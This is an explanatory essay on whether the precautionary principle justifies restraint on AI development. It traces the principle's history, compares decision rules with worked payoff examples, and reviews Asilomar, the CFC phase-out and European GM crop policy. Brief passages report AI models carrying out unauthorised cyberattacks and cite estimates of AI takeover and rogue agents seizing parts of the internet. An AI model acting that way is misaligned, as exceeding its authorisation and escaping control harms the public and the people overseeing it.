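# Does the precautionary principle justify restraint on AI, given the risks from nuclear weapons and climate change?

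## The question and the background it needs

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science), and professors who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change. The statement does not mention climate change, and the release gives no reason for the omission. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the omission may not reflect a ranking.

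The statement sets a priority but doesn't recommend a policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble in which the organisers said they aimed to open up discussion, because people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. A government that fully agreed with the statement could either fund more safety research or ban the most capable systems.

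The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proven that the harm will occur. On its face, the principle favours holding AI back. But the world already faces dangers from nuclear weapons and climate change. Advanced AI might help people deal with those dangers, or it might make nuclear war more likely. A public campaign about AI might also draw concern away from both nuclear weapons and climate change.

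The question has become urgent in late 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that AI models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and that six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Donald Trump in September. In November Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. The Democrats take over Congress next year, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious bills that would let the US government block dangerous models (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

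### Where the principle came from

The precautionary principle began in German environmental law. In the 1970s, as forests declined and the sea became more polluted, German lawmakers adopted a clean air act that banned substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. The German term for this reasoning is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, which means roughly "taking care in advance". Some accounts trace the idea to a German ideal of good household management in the 1930s. Konrad von Moltke translated the term as "the precautionary principle" when he explained the concept to a British audience in 1988.

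Alongside these legal developments, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology had extended the reach of human action, and that ethics therefore had to consider effects in the far future. He wanted people to act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". His concern for the survival of humanity as a whole is much closer to the fear behind the 2023 statement than the concerns of a clean air act are.

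Diplomats then wrote the idea into international documents. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) held that an activity should not go ahead until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. Ten years later, the governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a milder version. Principle 15 of their declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a state may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures. In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and agreed on a version stricter than Rio's. Their statement calls for precautionary measures where an activity threatens human health or the environment, and it puts the burden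 of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The precautionary principle's legal standing varies by jurisdiction. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty bases environmental policy on it, and European courts have treated it as a general principle of law. In international negotiations, the United States has resisted the word "principle" and preferred "approach", because an approach is less likely to bind a court than a principle of law.

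Nobody wrote these texts with AI in mind. The Rio Declaration is about environmental degradation. The Wingspread Statement adds human health, which an out-of-control AI could certainly damage, but it was written to address industrial activity. No existing precautionary rule has the authority to settle the question for AI, so anyone who applies the principle to AI is borrowing its reasoning. That seems reasonable, because the idea that one may act against a grave danger before it is proven does not depend on the danger being a chemical.

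### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and restraint

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If people handed control of their future to machines and could never take it back, that could be such a loss even if nobody died.

Nuclear war shows why catastrophic and existential risks need to be kept distinct. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing defenders of technological progress, discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tried to rule out ways AI might cause extinction. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world does not have enough usable warheads to kill everyone. Such a war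 could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. That makes it a catastrophic risk, but it is an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild.

Many writers use "existential risk" more loosely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, applies the term to nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and AI. The Bulletin maintains the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 it moved the Clock forward four seconds, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons.

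How AI compares with nuclear weapons and climate change can depend heavily on whether the standard is extinction or catastrophe. If only extinction counts, nuclear war and climate change largely drop out, and AI is one of the few risks left. If catastrophe counts, all three stay in, and the case about AI no longer depends on a machine escaping human control, because a person using AI to start an epidemic would be enough. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay, which is sceptical of slowing AI down, rejects extinction as the standard for judging AI safety. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, which supports slowing down, doesn't require extinction either, and argues that swarms of rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough.

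Restraint means any deliberate limit on developing more capable AI. The mildest form is a conditional safety threshold, a level of capability that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI proposed such thresholds in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Pacing is stricter and slows the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who set out the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic has since delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The strictest form is a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to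 ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

Some measures that people describe as AI safety fall outside the definition of restraint. A rule that makes companies assess their models or admit outside evaluators does not slow anything by itself. It becomes restraint once somebody may halt a training run or a release because of what the evaluators find. A limit on use, such as a law that kept AI out of hiring decisions, also falls outside the definition because it would leave every developer free to build the next model. The definition does not depend on motive. The Irish Times columnist reports the suspicion that AI executives want a slowdown mainly because their race has become ruinously expensive, and a slowdown they agreed on for that reason would still be restraint.

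### The argument in five premises

The same column contains an informal version of the argument for restraint. Its writer holds that slowing down is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". The writer assumes that such a rule works and does not consider whether the slowdown could itself cause a disaster. Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Some version of the precautionary principle gives usable guidance.
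2. The development of advanced AI meets the conditions of that version.
3. The same rule does not forbid restraint itself.
4. The existing risks from nuclear weapons and climate change do not reverse the verdict.
5. Campaigning for restraint does not cost more, through attention lost to those existing risks, than it gains.

If all five premises hold, the principle justifies some proportionate restraint on AI. A precaution is proportionate if it fits the threat and does not create another threat that the same rule would forbid. The conclusion is modest because it does not commit its defenders to any particular measure, so a person can accept every premise and still oppose a ban. This also makes the argument harder to refute, since a successful objection to a ban may not apply to a two-month waiting period.

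The first three premises are in tension. Any version of the precautionary principle has to specify how bad a possible harm must be before the rule applies (its damage condition) and how much evidence of the harm is required (its knowledge condition). If a coherent story about disaster counts as enough evidence, AI easily meets the knowledge condition. But there is also a coherent story in which restraint lets an authoritarian state reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else, so by the same standard the principle would also count against restraint. A stricter standard of evidence would rule out speculative objections to restraint, but it would also make the case against AI harder to prove. A defender of the argument has to find a single pair of conditions under which premises 2 and 3 are both true.

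The argument would not need premises 4 and 5 if AI were the only large danger. Premise 3 is about harm that restraint would cause, while premise 4 is about harm that threatens people whether or not AI is restrained, and that a more capable AI might reduce. These existing risks could also count in favour of restraint, for instance if AI made a nuclear exchange more likely. Premise 4 requires only that they do not turn the overall case against restraint. Premise 5 is about advocacy. Someone might agree that governments ought to restrain AI and still think that a loud public campaign for it would do more harm than good.

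Each premise has opponents. Against premise 1, the American writer Stewart Brand called the principle self-cancelling because science never fully establishes anything, including the principle itself, and the physicist Freeman Dyson complained in 2001 that it forbids people to balance costs against benefits. Dyson's complaint applies to the strictest wordings but largely not to the Rio Declaration's, which asks for cost-effective measures.

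The *Breakthrough Journal* essay disputes premise 2. It finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition and calls many of the routes from AI to catastrophe speculative at best. It accepts that AI brings real new risks through misuse, so how far it disagrees with the premise depends on how much damage and what kind of evidence the chosen rule requires. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is much more worried. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover close to 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

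The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of premise 3. He argues that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, including precautions, because every course carries some risk. Amodei objects only to the most severe measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, but in the same paragraph he asks the industry to slow down. Trump's resistance is broader. The Associated Press reported that he has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he views as critical to global competition.

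People who want superintelligence soon, as a remedy for other dangers, reject premise 4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has set out their reasoning, which is that a superintelligence that turned out well could lower many other risks, so each year of delay prolongs exposure to them. Critics who regard talk of extinction as a distraction dispute premise 5. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay complains that such talk draws attention away from the ways people might misuse AI. Whether it also reduces concern about nuclear weapons and climate change is an empirical question about public opinion and political effort.

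## The precautionary principle stated exactly

The slogan "better safe than sorry" fits almost any policy, so judging whether the precautionary principle gives usable guidance requires looking at its exact wordings. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that the many published wordings each contain a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, which is the action to take once an activity meets both conditions.

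*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version by the philosopher Daniel Steel that shows the three parts clearly. The damage condition is a catastrophe, the knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause one, and the remedy is to phase the activity out or restrict it heavily. Changing any one part produces a different principle. If the damage condition is lowered to "any harm to health", the rule covers most of medicine. If the knowledge condition is raised to "a proven causal link", the rule is no longer precautionary. If the remedy is only "study the matter further", hardly anyone would object to the rule.

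The economist Alan Randall expressed the structure as a formula with three variables, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces. If there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, society should use a remedy more potent than R. Randall lets the variables depend on one another. For example, a remedy that will produce evidence about the threat, such as a monitored trial period, needs less evidence to justify it than one that will not.

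According to Hopster, a philosopher who writes on climate uncertainty, all scholars in the field seem to agree that the knowledge condition requires the threat to be at least a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. They agree much less on what makes a possibility realistic. David Resnik, another philosopher, asks for scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as a close precedent or a good fit with accepted theory. He adds that a threat can be plausible even if scientists think it will almost certainly never happen.

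### Weak and strong versions

Weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's, only limit the reasons people may give for doing nothing. A minister can't cite unsettled science as a reason to refuse a measure, but can still refuse it because it costs too much. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see this as more than a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before acting against serious damage. The logic is fair, but the truism may still be worth writing into law, because regulators have often disregarded dangers for lack of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where proof of the link with lung disease came too late for many people.

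Strong versions require action, and many of them, like the Wingspread Statement, also move the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent only has to prove safety up to some chosen standard, and it is a misconception to read the requirement, as critics do, as proof of absolute safety, which nobody could supply. The strictness of a strong version therefore depends heavily on the chosen standard, which the Wingspread Statement doesn't specify.

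The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A maker has a reason not to investigate its product if the product stays legal until somebody shows that it is harmful, but it has a reason to pay for the research if it has to show safety first. This is a practical argument for strong versions of the principle, and it holds even if the product turns out to be harmless.

### Three rules applied to one decision

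Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology to be developed. Development is worth +100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it fails, while restraint is worth a guaranteed +10. The numbers are invented and represent overall value.

One way to decide is by expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. At a 10% chance of failure, developing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. At a 5% chance, it is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = +45. Another is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A third is to prohibit any option with more than an 8% chance of failure.

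| Rule | 10% chance of failure | 5% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Restrain (−10 against +10) | Develop (+45 against +10) |
| Maximin | Restrain (−1,000 against +10) | Restrain (−1,000 against +10) |
| No risk above 8% | Restrain (developing is forbidden) | Developing is allowed |

The 8% rule only eliminates options. At 5% it eliminates neither, so the government needs a second rule to choose between them. If it uses expected value, it chooses to develop.

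Maximin gives the same answer in both columns because it does not depend on how probable each outcome is. It would recommend restraint even at a one-in-a-million chance of failure, where the expected value of developing is almost +100. The size of the gain doesn't matter either, so a success worth +1,000,000 would change nothing. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. If restraint carried even a tiny chance of −1,001, maximin would recommend developing.

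Expected value and the 8% rule agree in both columns only because of the numbers used. With these payoffs, the two options break even at a failure chance of about 8.2%, very near the rule's threshold. If success paid +1,000, developing would be worth +800 at a 10% chance of failure, but the 8% rule would still forbid it. If failure cost 10,000, developing would be worth −405 at a 5% chance of failure, but the rule would still allow it. A fixed threshold doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so it makes sense only if somebody chose it with a particular harm in mind.

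Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret, which measures how far each result falls short of the best result that was available. A government that develops the technology and fails ends up 1,010 worse off than if it had held back. If the technology would have worked, a government that holds back ends up 90 worse off than if it had developed it. The rule selects the option with the smaller maximum shortfall, which here is restraint. Unlike maximin, it gives some weight to lost benefits, so it would select development if success were worth more than +1,020.

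The example is artificial in that it gives the government a probability. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, of uncertainty when they know the outcomes but lack reliable probabilities, and of ignorance when they don't even know all the outcomes. Most defenders of precaution have uncertainty or ignorance in mind. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two grounds for focusing on the worst case: that people should decide pessimistically when they can't assign sharp probabilities, and that worse scenarios deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are sharp. Only the second could justify choosing restraint when the probability is known to be 5%, as in the example.

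### Maximin under conditions

Maximin is too cautious to serve as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 units, depending on circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible 8 units to protect one. This would be absurd if the favourable circumstances were 99% likely.

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner's principle is to choose the option with the best worst outcome when:

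1. nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have outcomes the decision-makers can't accept;
4. the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The payoff example fails the first condition because its probabilities are known, so Gardiner's principle does not apply to it. If they were unknown, the answer would depend on the second condition, which concerns how much people care about the difference between +10 and +100. A society that is comfortable at +10 might care little, but one with many sick people whom the technology could cure would care a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads this second condition as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, which makes the size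 of the gain matter much less.

The main objection is that the principle applies too rarely. People usually want precaution for technologies with large potential benefits, and in those cases many decision-makers do care about gains above the minimum. Gardiner replies that the principle fits cases where precaution already seems justified, such as buying insurance. He also argues that people who disagree about climate policy are disagreeing about whether the principle's conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, and not about the principle itself. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because a rule that people can use to identify exactly what they disagree about is useful even if it doesn't settle the disagreement.

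*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the core cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. If so, Gardiner has described one precautionary rule among several. That would undermine his calling it a "core" principle, but it would not matter to anyone who needs just one workable rule.

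### Fitting the precaution to the threat

Steel's own version, which doesn't use maximin, begins with a constraint on decision procedures. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, so whatever procedure a government adopts has to work without certainty. The second element is Manson's structure. If a threat meets the harm condition under the chosen knowledge condition, the government should take the recommended precaution.

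The third element is proportionality, which Steel divides into two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

Steel uses the consistency test to answer the charge that precaution forbids every option. A knowledge condition that accepts any coherent story about disaster fails the test, because it rules out restraint as well as development. Steel would tighten the condition, perhaps by requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism, but only as far as needed to remove the contradiction. In the payoff example, restraint has a certain payoff of +10, so it passes the test.

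The efficiency test matters when there is more than one way to be careful. Suppose the government could also allow slow development, which removes the chance of failure and has a payoff of +60. Both slow development and restraint prevent the loss of 1,000, but Steel's principle selects slow development because it sacrifices less. Maximin selects it too, while the 8% rule permits both.

A critic can object that the procedure gives too much freedom to whoever runs it. The analyst picks a safety target, which defines the harm, and then adjusts the knowledge condition until the rule stops contradicting itself. Two analysts with different targets may reach opposite policies. Steel's framework limits the adjustment, since the knowledge condition can't be so demanding that uncertainty leads to continual delay, but it doesn't limit the choice of target in the same way. However, any regulator has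 to decide how much safety to aim for, and it is better for the public to see that decision than to have it hidden in a formula.

### Catastrophes and margins of safety

Cass Sunstein, who thinks strong versions rule out every option, nevertheless defends a narrow version of his own. In his article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he calls it the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. When the worst outcome of a risk would be catastrophic, regulators should take special measures against it, even if they can't judge reliably how probable it is. They must also consider what the measures cost and whether the measures create catastrophic risks of their own. (Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, a philosopher, later used the same name for a different rule with eight conditions.)

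Sunstein's principle has weaker and stronger versions. Under the most modest, regulators should take the expected value of unlikely catastrophes seriously, because people often neglect dangers they have never experienced. Under a stronger version, society also pays for a margin of safety beyond what expected value would justify, as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. The strongest version applies when regulators can't assign probabilities at all. They should then follow maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, provided that removing the worst case doesn't cost too much.

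In the payoff example, at a 5% chance of failure, developing has an expected value of +45 and restraint +10, so a government that restrains gives up 35 to avoid the possible loss of 1,000. The modest form recommends developing. The form with a margin recommends restraint if the government thinks that protection is worth giving up 35, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is.

The usual complaint is that such a principle is redundant. Sunstein's defenders can concede this about the modest form, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis done carefully. A government could get the same result by telling its analysts not to overlook rare disasters. The other two forms add something, because expected value contains no margin of safety and can't be calculated without probabilities. But the principle sets no size for the margin, so two governments could both follow it and spend very different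 amounts on the same threat.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and former options trader, set out a much stricter version with Rupert Read and three others in 2014. They hold that if an action carries a suspected risk of severe harm to the whole public domain, such as global health or the global environment, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it.

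Their reason rests on the mathematics of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler runs out of money and has to leave the table. If each independent exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, the chance of survival drops below one half at the fourteenth exposure and is under 8% after fifty. If p stays constant, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero as the exposures continue. Expected value favored developing at 5%, but a government that follows that rule every time a similar decision comes up will almost certainly be ruined in the end.

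A critic can point out that p need not stay the same. Suppose the first exposure carries a 5% risk, the next 2.5%, and each one after that half the risk of the one before. These risks add up to 10%, so the chance of surviving the infinite series is at least 90%. A society that learns quickly from each exposure can therefore take risks forever and probably survive. The formula gives a good reason to reduce the risk at each step, but it doesn't show that every step with some risk is wrong.

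Another objection is that near-certainty of safety is too much to ask, since someone can imagine almost any activity leading to ruin. Taleb and his co-authors reply that their rule covers only harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. They leave nuclear power on a modest scale to ordinary risk management, because they expect the damage from an accident to stay local, but they apply the rule to genetically modified crops. This narrows the rule a great deal, but applying it then depends mostly on judging which harms can spread, and people who accept the mathematics may well disagree about that.

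### Peterson's incoherence proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson has a more basic objection. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he offers two proofs that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes, where "fatal" means bad enough to trigger the principle.

Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, explains the result in plain language. Four conditions can't all be true together:

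- Precaution: if one option is more likely than another to end in an equally bad fatal outcome, prefer the safer one.
- Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another whatever happens, and sometimes better, prefer it.
- Archimedes: a worsening of the odds among ordinary outcomes can be exactly balanced by some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal one.
- Total order: the decision-maker can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle.

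The more careful version of Precaution applies only if both fatal outcomes have a non-negligible probability and one is *sufficiently* more likely than the other. Peterson thinks every defender of the principle must accept at least this version. Since he regards the other three conditions as fundamental to rational choice, he concludes that Precaution must be rejected.

A made-up example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a policy carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. A second policy raises the chance to 1.1% but gives people much better lives if all goes well, and the government judges it at least as good as the first. The government keeps making such exchanges until the chance of catastrophe reaches 3%. No single step makes catastrophe "sufficiently more likely", so Precaution doesn't rule any of them out. If each policy is at least as good as the one before, the last must be at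 least as good as the first. But 3% is well above 1%, so Precaution implies that the first policy is better. Stefánsson proves a result of this kind without using Dominance, and replaces exact balancing with the weaker assumption that some benefit can *at least* make up for some increase in catastrophic risk.

The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that such exchanges are sometimes acceptable. Boyer-Kassem rejects it. He argues that an outcome counts as fatal because ordinary benefits can't compensate for it, so anyone who accepts the precautionary principle has already rejected Archimedes, and the proof shows only that the two are incompatible. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, replies that the conflict requires much less than Peterson assumed. It arises if, in even one pair of options, the option with the sufficiently more likely catastrophe is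 still an acceptable choice, even for people who can't rank all their options.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's version of Precaution is a caricature, because it compares options only by their single most likely fatal outcome. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two repair plans. With illustrative numbers, the first plan kills the repair team in eight possible situations, each with a 5% chance, and the second kills them in one situation with a 15% chance. Peterson's condition favours the first plan, although it is far more likely to kill them. Stefánsson replies that situations with identical results should count as one, and that the condition is meant for simple cases with one fatal outcome per option. That answer seems sufficient, because a general principle that gives a bad result in a simple case is flawed however it handles complicated ones.

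Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection, which limits the result more, is that the proof assumes decision-makers can list the possible outcomes and compare at least some of them by likelihood. Some of the best-known precautionary failures didn't meet this assumption. For example, nobody who approved chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators, had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome. Stewart doubts that the principle has any interesting use without *some* list of outcomes, even a provisional one. Stefánsson accepts that his results don't cover cases of complete ignorance, though he thinks people are almost never so ignorant.

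Whether the proof matters to a version of the principle depends on whether that version allows trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. Stefánsson reports that Steel accepts the minimal condition as a consequence of his principle, and so has to deny Archimedes. Steel does deny it, arguing that exact balancing makes no sense without numbers, but Stefánsson designed his weaker assumption to survive that reply. The proof mostly does not affect Gardiner's principle, which applies only where judgements of likelihood are very insecure. Nor does it affect the weaker forms of Sunstein's principle, because they openly weigh costs against risks and do not include Precaution. Taleb and his co-authors can reject Archimedes for ruin without difficulty.

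Stefánsson observes, however, that most people support research on AI even though they know scholars have warned of catastrophe, because they hope for fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. People who reason this way already accept the kind of exchange that Archimedes describes, so they can't also hold that a sufficient increase in catastrophic risk is always decisive.

Stefánsson shows that a rule that ignores risks below a threshold and forbids all larger ones fails in another way. With a threshold of 8%, the rule allows each of two independent projects with a 5% chance of failure, but forbids the pair, because the chance that at least one fails is 9.75%. A regulator would therefore have to assess every project it will ever consider at once, which is impossible. The outcome also depends on the scope of choice, meaning whether the rule is applied to one decision or a whole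 series.

Peterson still thinks precaution can properly guide beliefs. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them all an experimental antibody at nearly the same time. If the researchers had assumed that the drug was dangerous until good evidence showed otherwise, ordinary reasoning would have led them to treat one volunteer first and wait. Peterson proposes that people assessing risks should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who systematically discount reassuring evidence may end up with a distorted picture of the world.

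Stewart offers a way to keep precaution as a guide to action by applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The decision-maker first discards any option that doesn't have the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities the evidence allows, then picks the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of failure between 5% and 10%. Developing is best at the low end and restraint at the high end, so both remain after the first step. The lowest expected value of developing is −10 and that of restraint is +10, so the government restrains. If the evidence narrows the range to between 1% and 5%, developing has an expected value of at least +45 throughout, so restraint is discarded at the first step and the government develops.

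The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, putting the avoidance of catastrophe first and using expected value only to choose among the remaining options. If the failure counts as a catastrophe, their order would favour restraint even in the narrower range. Both methods give definite answers without a single agreed probability, which is most of what premise 1 requires. They give different answers when a catastrophe is possible but the evidence makes it fairly unlikely.

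## How precaution was applied to earlier technologies

Even a consistent version of the principle can go wrong when officials apply it to a real technology. In February 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, tried to make the principle workable by turning it into a procedure in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a disguise for protecting their own industries.

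### The Commission's procedure

When somebody identifies a possible harm, scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. They describe the hazard and how severe its effects could be, estimate how many people or ecosystems it would reach, and combine these into a judgement of the risk, stating at each stage what they don't know. The precautionary principle applies only if they find reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. A minority scientific view counts too, provided the scientists who hold it are credible.

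Politicians make the next decision, because the Commission regards the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. They may pass a binding law, but they may also pay for research, warn the public or do nothing. Whatever they choose has to meet several tests:

- It must be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only adequate response.
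- It must treat comparable cases alike and resemble the measures already in force against similar, better understood risks.
- Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in the short and long term, and give public health more weight than money.
- Officials must review the measure as evidence arrives. It stays in force while the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so new knowledge ends it rather than a date on the calendar.

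The Commission also wants someone to be responsible for supplying the missing evidence. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already have to prove their products are safe before selling them. For other products, authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case, according to the official EUR-Lex summary, *The precautionary principle*.

The procedure is specific enough for officials to follow, but its weak point is the review. A measure that ends only when knowledge improves could last indefinitely if nobody does the research. The Commission warned governments not to use tight budgets as an excuse for long delays, but its guidelines weren't binding.

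Timing is a harder problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, a technology policy scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't predict its effects. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Precaution is one response, since it allows control before people know the effects. Collingridge preferred to keep technologies easy to correct by developing them in small steps with flexible designs, so that people could learn quickly and mistakes did little harm.

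### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, or carry antibiotic resistance into new species.

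In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried the group most. Researchers largely complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to proceed. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the estimated danger, but kept a few experiments off limits. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

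The general pause lasted about eight months, and the one on tumour virus work considerably longer. Researchers used the time to test whether the work was as dangerous as feared. In experiments in the late 1970s, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules. By 1982 Americans with diabetes could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

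Critics have long complained that scientists at Asilomar were judging their own field, and that the organisers left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. The complaint is fair, and it makes Asilomar limited evidence about public decision-making. But the way Asilomar handled one specific laboratory hazard closely matched the procedure the Commission set out 25 years later.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

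Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed much safer than earlier refrigerants when manufacturers introduced them around 1930, because they didn't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

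The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 because scientists had described a plausible way for them to destroy ozone, although nobody had yet measured any loss. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The original treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes became available, governments amended the treaty to phase the chemicals out completely. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave every country a reason to join.

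According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), which cite a United Nations estimate, action since the 1987 Montreal Protocol has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such totals rest on models of a world without the treaty, so the exact numbers are uncertain. CFCs also trap heat, and the same slides put the climate benefit at the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades.

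The Montreal Protocol also led many manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. The treaty gave governments a way to correct this, and in 2016 they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops feared new allergies and toxins, and the spread of modified genes to wild plants or harm to insects. Several governments blocked new approvals from 1998, creating an unofficial moratorium that lasted until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that the national bans it examined weren't based on proper risk assessments. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation for reasons such as land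 use or farm policy, without having to show evidence of danger.

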